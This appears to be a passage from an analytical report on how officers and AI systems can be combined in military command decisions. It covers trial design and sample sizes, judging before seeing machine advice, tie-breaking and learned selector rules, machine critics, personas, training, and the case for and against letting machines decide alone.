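One way to measure how well a machine's confidence tracks its accuracy is the chance that it is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means its confidence does not help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with several AIs that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed on this score. Each 0.1 increase in the score went with about two more percentage points of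 gain over the better partner. Two machines with the same test accuracy may therefore help a staff by quite different amounts.

Average accuracy does not show whether a team makes rare but disastrous mistakes. A team that gets 176 vehicles right but recommends striking two school buses is worse than one that gets 172 right and makes only harmless mistakes. A short trial may be too small to show that disasters are rare, even if none occurs. If there are no disasters in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 200 decisions without a disaster, the rate could still be 15 in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases without a disaster.

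Organisers can learn more quickly by planting dangerous cases, such as a target file that still lists a school as a barracks. They should report these results separately, because such cases are much more common in the trial than in real operations. The results show how often the team catches such an error, but not how often it occurs in real operations.

A trial that ends while the machine is still running can't show how officers perform when jamming cuts it off. To measure lasting skill, organisers would have to test officers without the machine before they receive it and again a year later, along with comparable officers who never had it. If the unaided accuracy of officers who use the machine falls from 80 to 76 per cent over the year, while that of officers without it rises from 80 to 82, the estimated loss is six percentage points. Comparing only the users before and after would show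 a loss of four. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled results do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills.

### How many decisions a trial needs

In the example of 200 vehicles, Team B got two more right than the machine. It differed from the machine in 20 cases and was right in 11 of them, about what tossing a coin would give. The result fits the definition of synergy but would be worthless as evidence of it.

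Suppose an army wants to know whether adding officers raises accuracy from the machine's 85 per cent to 90. By convention, a trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement (its power) and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p and q are the two accuracies and m is the average of them, the number of independent decisions needed in each arm is

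n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

With p at 0.85, q at 0.90 and m at 0.875, n is about 686. The number rises steeply as the gain shrinks.

| Machine's accuracy | Team's accuracy | Decisions needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | about 140 |
| 85% | 90% | about 686 |
| 85% | 86% | about 19,500 |

Almost no trial could therefore detect the one-point gain in the example. A commander might reasonably not care about a gain that small, but should then not accept a supplier's claim to have found it.

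These numbers are right only if decisions are independent, and 35 decisions by the same officer are not, because a good officer will be right more often. If 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between officers, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (35 − 1) × 0.05, or 2.7. The team arm would then need about 1,850 decisions, from 53 officers. Few trials are that large. Aref and colleagues had 40 people in each of the two human arms of their cyber-defence game, and calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.63 standard deviations. That is about the average gain of teams over people alone in the 2024 meta-analysis (0.64), and more than the average in the 2026 one (0.53).

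A study can need fewer cases if the team and the machine judge the same ones. Suppose they differ on 9 cases in 100, and the team is right in 7 of those and the machine in 2. The gain is again five points, but about 280 shared cases are enough to detect it, before allowing for differences between officers.

No staff could write that many plans for a trial, and dividing each plan into many small items does not solve the problem, because items from the same plan tend to pass or fail together. For this reason, *MA-Bench* treats its 1,257 items as ten independent scenarios. Its margins of error are about ±0.08, and the leading models score between 0.5 and 0.6, so the margins are too wide to separate adjacent models in the ranking.

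## Research on keeping the benefits in wartime

Researchers have proposed six main ways to arrange work between a person and a machine so that their differences improve decisions. Nearly all the evidence comes from rested civilians who faced no enemy. A headquarters needs an arrangement that still works when officers are tired and hurried and the enemy is using decoys.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

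An officer who writes down a judgement before seeing the machine's advice can compare the two, and has examined the evidence before the advice can draw attention to one part of it. However, people may grow attached to their first answer and then reject good advice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities on student teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a response and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing a recommendation from a language model, then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation from the start. Half of the recommendations agreed with a panel of experts and half contained a plausible mistake.

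| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right when the advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Judging before seeing the machine's advice gained 16.2 points when the advice was wrong and lost 1.0 when it was right. On these figures, judging first helps overall unless the machine is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. A classifier identifying familiar vehicles in clear weather might be that accurate, but a language model drafting a plan probably wouldn't be. The threshold is rough because the one-point loss could easily be due to chance.

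Other experiments show the attachment to first answers more clearly. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw the machine's advice only when it contradicted their answer. They kept correct answers 84 per cent of the time and wrong ones 41 per cent of the time, and overall they did no better than people who always saw the advice. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

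Officers who are short of time have a reason to look at the AI's advice before making their own judgement. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that, under time pressure, people answered significantly faster if they saw the AI's advice first, often with equal accuracy. Deadlines can also make people less likely to change their first answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time to decide. An officer who judges first and then has five seconds to read the advice may ignore it. It is less clear whether having little time before the advice makes people rely on AI more. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) reports that it does, while the 2023 paper describes a study that found no consistent effect.

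Maven puts its yellow boxes on a video for the analyst to validate, so an army that wanted analysts to judge first would have to hide the boxes initially. It could then randomise whether the officer or the machine judges first, using machines that are right 70, 90 and 98 per cent of the time and deadlines of 15 and 60 seconds. If Yan's result carries over to officers, judging first should stop helping them at some machine accuracy between 90 and 98 per cent.

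### Letting a rule settle disagreements

If people cling to their first answers when a machine disagrees, another person can settle the disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a machine judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person judges the case to break the tie.

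They compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten data sets, which contained more than 41,000 human decisions about skin cancer, faked videos, news headlines and other matters. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The difference lay in how each method handled disagreements:

| | People who received the advice | Tie-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the machine when it was right | 34% | 71% |
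| Sided against the machine when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The tree therefore did about 10 points better than advice when the machine was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the tree would stop helping once the machine's accuracy fell to about 53 per cent. At the Pentagon's 2024 accuracy figure for Maven, about 60 per cent, the tree would do about 1.5 points better than advice. At the bad-weather figure, below 30 per cent, it would do more than five points worse.

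In the earlier vehicle example, an officer is right 80 per cent of the time and a machine 85 per cent, and they disagree in 29 cases out of 100. If a second officer, whose errors were independent of both, settled those disagreements with 80 per cent accuracy, the team would be right 91 per cent of the time. In these data, however, the tie-breakers often made the same errors as the machine. With a second officer who did only as well as they did, the team would be right just under 86 per cent of the time, barely better than the machine alone.

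Berger and colleagues calculated their results by combining answers that people had given separately, so no one in the study broke a tie. An officer who knows that a colleague and a machine disagree may examine the case more carefully, or may side with the colleague out of loyalty or respect for rank. A military trial should have people break the ties themselves and hide from half of them who gave which answer.

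The rule also needs staff. Ties arose in 20 to 49 per cent of cases. If each judgement takes four minutes, a thousand decisions an hour would need 67 officers to make the first judgements and another 13 to 33 to break ties. A headquarters under attack could not spare that many, though it could reserve its best officers for breaking ties. The weakest third of participants gained 17 points over AI advice when a strong performer broke their ties.

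A simpler rule is to follow whichever partner is more confident, but it works only if confidence tracks accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, people received advice from machines that were equally accurate but differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. People were right about 55 per cent of the time before the advice and between 67 and 78 per cent after it, depending on how well the machine's confidence tracked its accuracy. Decoys could make the rule fail by making a machine confident in a wrong answer.

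### A trained selector in chess

A program can also learn from past cases whom to follow. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this idea in detail in a chess study in which Maia and Leela played as a team. A series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008 inspired the study. Teams of a person and a chess program consistently won them, although programs could already beat the best human players.

To train the selector, the researchers ran games and recorded every position where Maia and Leela chose different moves. They played each of these positions to the end of the game twice, once with each move, and the current version of the selector made all later choices. The two results showed which partner was better to follow in that position. The researchers trained a network on these results, used the improved network to play more games, and repeated the process. They had more than 28,000 opening positions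 for training and tested the selector on 500 others, playing each from both sides.

The selector's input was the board position, without the two suggested moves, yet it outperformed the strong chess engine that evaluated the moves themselves. It learned a little about chess, since it paid more attention to pieces under attack even though it was not given the rules for how pieces move. It paid no special attention to the squares involved in its partners' moves, which suggests that it was not predicting those moves.

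The researchers then looked for a pattern that a player could use, such as trusting Maia late in the game or when the king is hemmed in. No single feature explained much. A network that combined many such features in complicated ways still achieved synergy, but a simple weighted sum of them always chose the same partner. If military command is similar, officers will not find a short rule for when to trust the machine, and commanders will not get a useful reason when the selector overrules them.

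Most of the possible gain seemed to lie in a few decisions. The manager that could simulate the rest of the game did best by far, and it rarely followed the weaker partner. Such rare cases are hard to learn from, especially when one partner is much stronger. The trained selector still achieved synergy when Leela was moderately stronger, but not when Leela was much stronger.

The method relies on features of chess that command lacks.

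| In the chess study | In command |
|---|---|
| Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss | People may dispute for years whether an operation succeeded |
| The researchers could replay a position with the other move | Nobody can fight the same river crossing twice |
| Both partners see the whole board | Each sees part of the situation, and some of it is false |
| The opponent was the same program in training and testing | The enemy changes, and studies the other side |
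| The partners never changed | Officers tire and move on, and developers update the software |
| The selector chose between two moves | A commander can merge two plans or wait |

The "human" was also a program. An army could use a simulator to replay a crossing, but a selector trained on those replays would learn whether the human or the machine performs better in the simulator, not necessarily in a real crossing.

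Medical researchers train similar selectors to decide whether a program or a doctor should handle a case. Most treat the person's ability as fixed. Suppose a selector sends an officer cases that the officer gets right 85 per cent of the time and the machine gets right 80 per cent of the time. On the third night without proper sleep, the officer's accuracy on these cases falls to 70 per cent. The selector keeps sending them, so the team's accuracy on them is ten points lower than if the machine had handled them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a selector that tracks the person's recent record, which improved team performance on images, including chest X-rays, and on detecting hate speech. This requires prompt feedback on whether recent answers were right, and a targeting cell may not find out for days. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*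 (2026) lists missing answers and changes in experts' behaviour among the conditions its analysis does not cover.

The selector chooses almost instantly, but collecting enough marked cases to train it could take months. A week-long exercise with known targets would be a fair test. In the first days, organisers could train two selectors, one fixed and one that tracks officers' recent accuracy. They could then introduce new decoys and compare the two selectors on the last night.

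### Dividing the work

People and machines can also do different parts of a task, which worked well in the pooled experiments. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank where software scores loan applications and loan officers decide the borderline ones. At the river, a program could calculate the fuel each plan needs while military officers judge which feint the enemy general would believe.

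Military planners may benefit from choosing the problems themselves and having the machine look for solutions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) gave a language model 100 product ideas from students and asked it to solve the same problems in other ways. This produced more varied ideas than most other strategies tested. Asking for one idea at a time in separate sessions made the ideas much more alike. A staff could therefore name several separate problems, such as hiding the bridging equipment or delaying the enemy reserve, and have the model propose answers to each. The study measured how much product ideas differed in wording and meaning, so it provides little evidence about whether a plan would work.

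Dividing tasks between people and machines saves time because nobody does the same work twice, but it also removes the second judgement, so a wrong fuel figure enters the plan unless somebody checks it. If jamming cuts the link to the machine, staff may have to do work they haven't practised for months. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) calls this division the "Centaur" approach and contrasts it with a "Cyborg" approach, in which a person and a machine work on everything together. A useful experiment would give staffs the same problem under both arrangements and disconnect the machine halfway through.

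### The machine as critic

Another proposal is for officers to write the plan and the machine to look for faults in it. A critic can be useful even if it plans badly, since pointing out that a bridge is too weak for tanks is easier than planning a crossing. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest using language models as a "devil's advocate" to expose hidden assumptions. Silver and colleagues propose that the models play the enemy while planners test a course of action.

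Few numbers support this. The best military figure still comes from the staff-college wargame, where a model worked out the enemy's reactions and groups found 40 per cent more risks and branches. There is more evidence for making the person the critic. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people followed bad advice less often if they first had to consider why it might be wrong. People often found the most effective versions the most frustrating, so tired officers would probably try to bypass them.

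A machine critic wastes staff time mainly through false alarms. If it raises 20 objections to a plan and only three are valid, staff who spend three minutes on each will take an hour to find three faults. That is worthwhile three days before a river crossing, but with 20 minutes left, they will either skim the list or dismiss it. Officers may also check their own work less carefully if they expect a machine to do it, and a critic trained on their doctrine will tend not to flag the assumptions they share.

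*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) offers a good design for a military trial. Students chose courses with a human adviser. Some versions contained no error, and in others the adviser missed an invalid choice, which an AI either flagged automatically or helped with only when the adviser asked. A military trial could do the same with sound plans and plans containing a planted fault, and count how often the critic's objections led staffs to make a sound plan worse.

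### Consulting several models

Language models share many errors, so a staff that wants several independent opinions needs models that make different errors. A simpler alternative is to have one model play several people, and the evidence for this varies with what the staff want to use it for.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted ideas into categories and counted the distinct combinations in sets of 830.

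| Source of the ideas | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| Language model with default settings | 85 |
| Model reasoning step by step | 152 |
| People | 196 |
| Model reasoning step by step and playing ordinary people | 240 |

Personas can make one model's ideas as varied as a crowd's, but they add much less variety to its reasoning. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead (2026) gave simulated people the personality traits and thinking styles of human profiles and set them the same tests as 473 adults. The simulated people's descriptions of themselves on questionnaires varied about as much as they should, but their performance on reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer was far too uniform. Even in the three runs where they fell for some of the tempting answers, 49 to 85 per cent got full marks, compared with under 10 per cent of the adults.

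A staff can therefore use personas to widen its list of courses of action, but ten personas that approve a plan should count as roughly one opinion. The models answer in parallel, so the added work is reading and comparing their answers. A hurried staff may stop at the first answer or take agreement between similar models as confirmation. To test this arrangement, an army could add another judge to the same officer and machine on a few hundred cases with known answers, some involving decoys. The added judge would be a similar model in one group, a differently built program in another and a second officer in a third. The organisers would then count the cases that every judge in a group got wrong.

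### Training with known outcomes

In a simulation, officers can find out straight away whether they were right to follow the machine. There is evidence that explanations may help when people also get feedback, and giving that feedback in a simulation takes no time during battle.

Experience with a task is not enough to protect people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

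Those first ten cases resemble an exercise in which the software always works, and an army that trains that way may teach its officers the same trust. If a machine errs in 2% of cases, officers will see only about two mistakes to learn from in a 100-case exercise. If the organisers plant 30 errors, officers will see plenty of mistakes but may learn to distrust a good machine. Telling them afterwards how often the real system errs might correct this, but that would need testing.

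Silver and colleagues argue for structured training, citing a study in which trained AI users showed gains of 43 per cent if they were below-average performers and 17 per cent if they were above average. The speed figures they quote from the same study compare trained users with people who had no AI, so they reflect the combined effect of training and AI.

Officers also need practice without the machine. Air University's list of research questions, *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, summarizes a 2025 thesis by Michael Brode that recommends training officers both with and without automation. Another thesis on the list, by Justin Gates, cites the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after the aircraft lost its airspeed data and the pilots had to fly manually without enough preparation. What officers learn in simulation can go out of date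 when developers update the software or the enemy does something the simulation didn't include. A trial should therefore retest officers after three months, using new software and new decoys, when they are short of sleep.

### What the research agendas ask for

National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a report on American military needs, dates from before language models reached headquarters. Its committee judged that human-AI teams would not beat people or AI alone unless people could understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time. It proposed two measures that armed forces could still use:

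- Time to resolve uncertainty, divided by the time available. If a system needs 50 seconds to establish what an approaching aircraft is and the crew has 60, the ratio is 0.83, which leaves people ten seconds. The committee wanted it well below 1.
- The over-promise rate, meaning the share of uses in which a system falls short of expectations. A supplier can lower it by improving the software or by promising less.

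The committee also thought it "highly unlikely" that future AI would handle unstructured problems fast enough for real missions. That now looks too pessimistic, since language models draft plans for such problems in seconds, though these drafts may not reduce the uncertainty.

Gonzalez and colleagues organise their agenda around reasoning, memory and attention. Software might record who in a large staff knows about a certain bridge, while people judge whether that knowledge is still good. Gonzalez and colleagues also want studies that follow teams over long periods, because most of the evidence comes from laboratories and prototypes. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 70 researchers, who most often named a lack of theory as the obstacle to progress. Chen and colleagues argue that developers should train AI to produce good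 outcomes over a whole series of interactions, because an answer that a user likes today may encourage too much reliance later.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, comes closest to the problem of command. Pfaff, of the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have none. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, and test scores are a good reason to trust a machine with it. Predicting what an enemy general intends is closer to a mystery, and a failed plan may still have been the best one available. For such questions Pfaff would ask about the "cognitive fit" of the whole system of people and machines with its surroundings:

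- Does it present the relevant information clearly?
- Does it produce plausible explanations that people can act on?
- Does feedback lead it to revise them?

Pfaff sensibly warns against using a classifier's test score to judge a planning tool, but does not say how to measure fit. A staff could easily conclude after any success that its fit was good. Scoring a plan's checkable predictions would be a firmer test.

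The most practical questions are on Air University's list, including when to trust AI, how many machines one person can control and how to train leaders. The list also calls the wide use of artificial general intelligence a "strategic certainty". One of the theses it summarises takes the opposite view, that a capable human workforce will consistently outperform any autonomous system, and both positions leave little for research to find out.

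The agendas largely agree that people should remain responsible, that officers should train with the systems they will use, and that good test scores for the machine alone are not enough. They disagree about whether a machine should think like a person. Gonzalez and Heidari earlier proposed that AI could complement people by emulating human thought. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* rejects this. A machine that models how its commander thinks may predict when the commander will misread its advice. But if it also reasons like the commander when it forms that advice, it will make more of the same mistakes. Developers could try to build a machine that models the commander's thinking but uses a different method to solve the problem itself.

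The sources also disagree about reliability. Pfaff cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The National Academies hold that trust in a system rests partly on its performing as promised. A more reliable machine can still leave fewer mistakes in total, so the danger Zerilli and colleagues describe matters most where a single missed error could be disastrous.

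Anyone who can recruit volunteers can do much of this research openly, including studies of the order of judgements, tie-breakers, personas and feedback. Other questions depend on records that armed forces keep secret: how often Maven is wrong in combat, how often officers overrule it and are right, which decoys fool it, and what investigators found after a bad strike. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew that a classifier fails in fog would attack in fog. An army could still give cleared outside researchers counts of how often officers and the software were right or wrong, and publish the results once the software has changed.

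### Letting the machine decide alone

If a machine is reliably better at some kind of decision, an army could let the machine decide instead of looking for the best human-machine team. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should be involved at all when simply following the AI would do better. In one data set from Berger and colleagues' study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time and the machine was right 87 per cent of the time. Under the researchers' own formula, which assumes independent errors, the confirmation tree would be right about 70 per cent of the time, 17 points lower than the machine alone.

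Delegation also frees time. If a machine made 900 of every 1,000 decisions an hour, seven officers could spend about four minutes on each of the remaining 100. Checking all 1,000 at that pace would take 67 officers. Murray and colleagues propose a partial version of this delegation, in which a person still makes the decision to use force.

A strong objection is that "reliably better" describes past cases. The National Academies warn that many learned systems are brittle on data unlike their training data. An army could have the machine pass unfamiliar cases to an officer, but Gonzalez and colleagues note that AI can fail silently and with high confidence in those conditions. Officers may also fail on unfamiliar cases, so a trial has to compare officers and machines on new kinds of cases before anyone can say which should handle them.

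An enemy can also search for a system's blind spots. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a program that beat a superhuman Go-playing system, even though people could easily beat the program. An army that delegates a decision to software therefore gives the enemy a fixed system to study, and any weakness the enemy finds is present in every copy. Developers can repair a known blind spot, but in war they may learn of it from a defeat.

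The objection about accountability applies however accurate a machine is, because a machine cannot be held responsible for a death. American policy on autonomous weapons approaches the problem through the commander, who can be held responsible for the decision to delegate and the limits set on it. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to control each action as it happens. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that the boundaries of human control may still blur as systems improve and people come to rely on them. Many small extensions of what machines are allowed to do could leave a commander responsible for something nobody deliberately chose.

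Requiring an officer to approve each decision does not necessarily give that officer meaningful control. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies, listed five conditions for such control: free choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target meets few of these conditions. Openly delegating decisions to the system within written limits may make it easier to say who was responsible than requiring an approval everyone knows is a formality.

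The case for delegation is strongest for narrow, frequent and urgent decisions whose right answer can be established afterwards, such as assigning interceptors to incoming missiles. It is weak for choosing where to cross a river, because nobody can show that the machine is reliably better at that. Where an army does delegate, officers could stay in practice by judging a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers. If they reviewed 50 of a thousand decisions and the machine's error rate rose from 2 to 10 per cent, the expected number of machine errors in the sample would rise from one to five. The officers would notice only if they could find out the right answers and had not been fooled by the same enemy deception.
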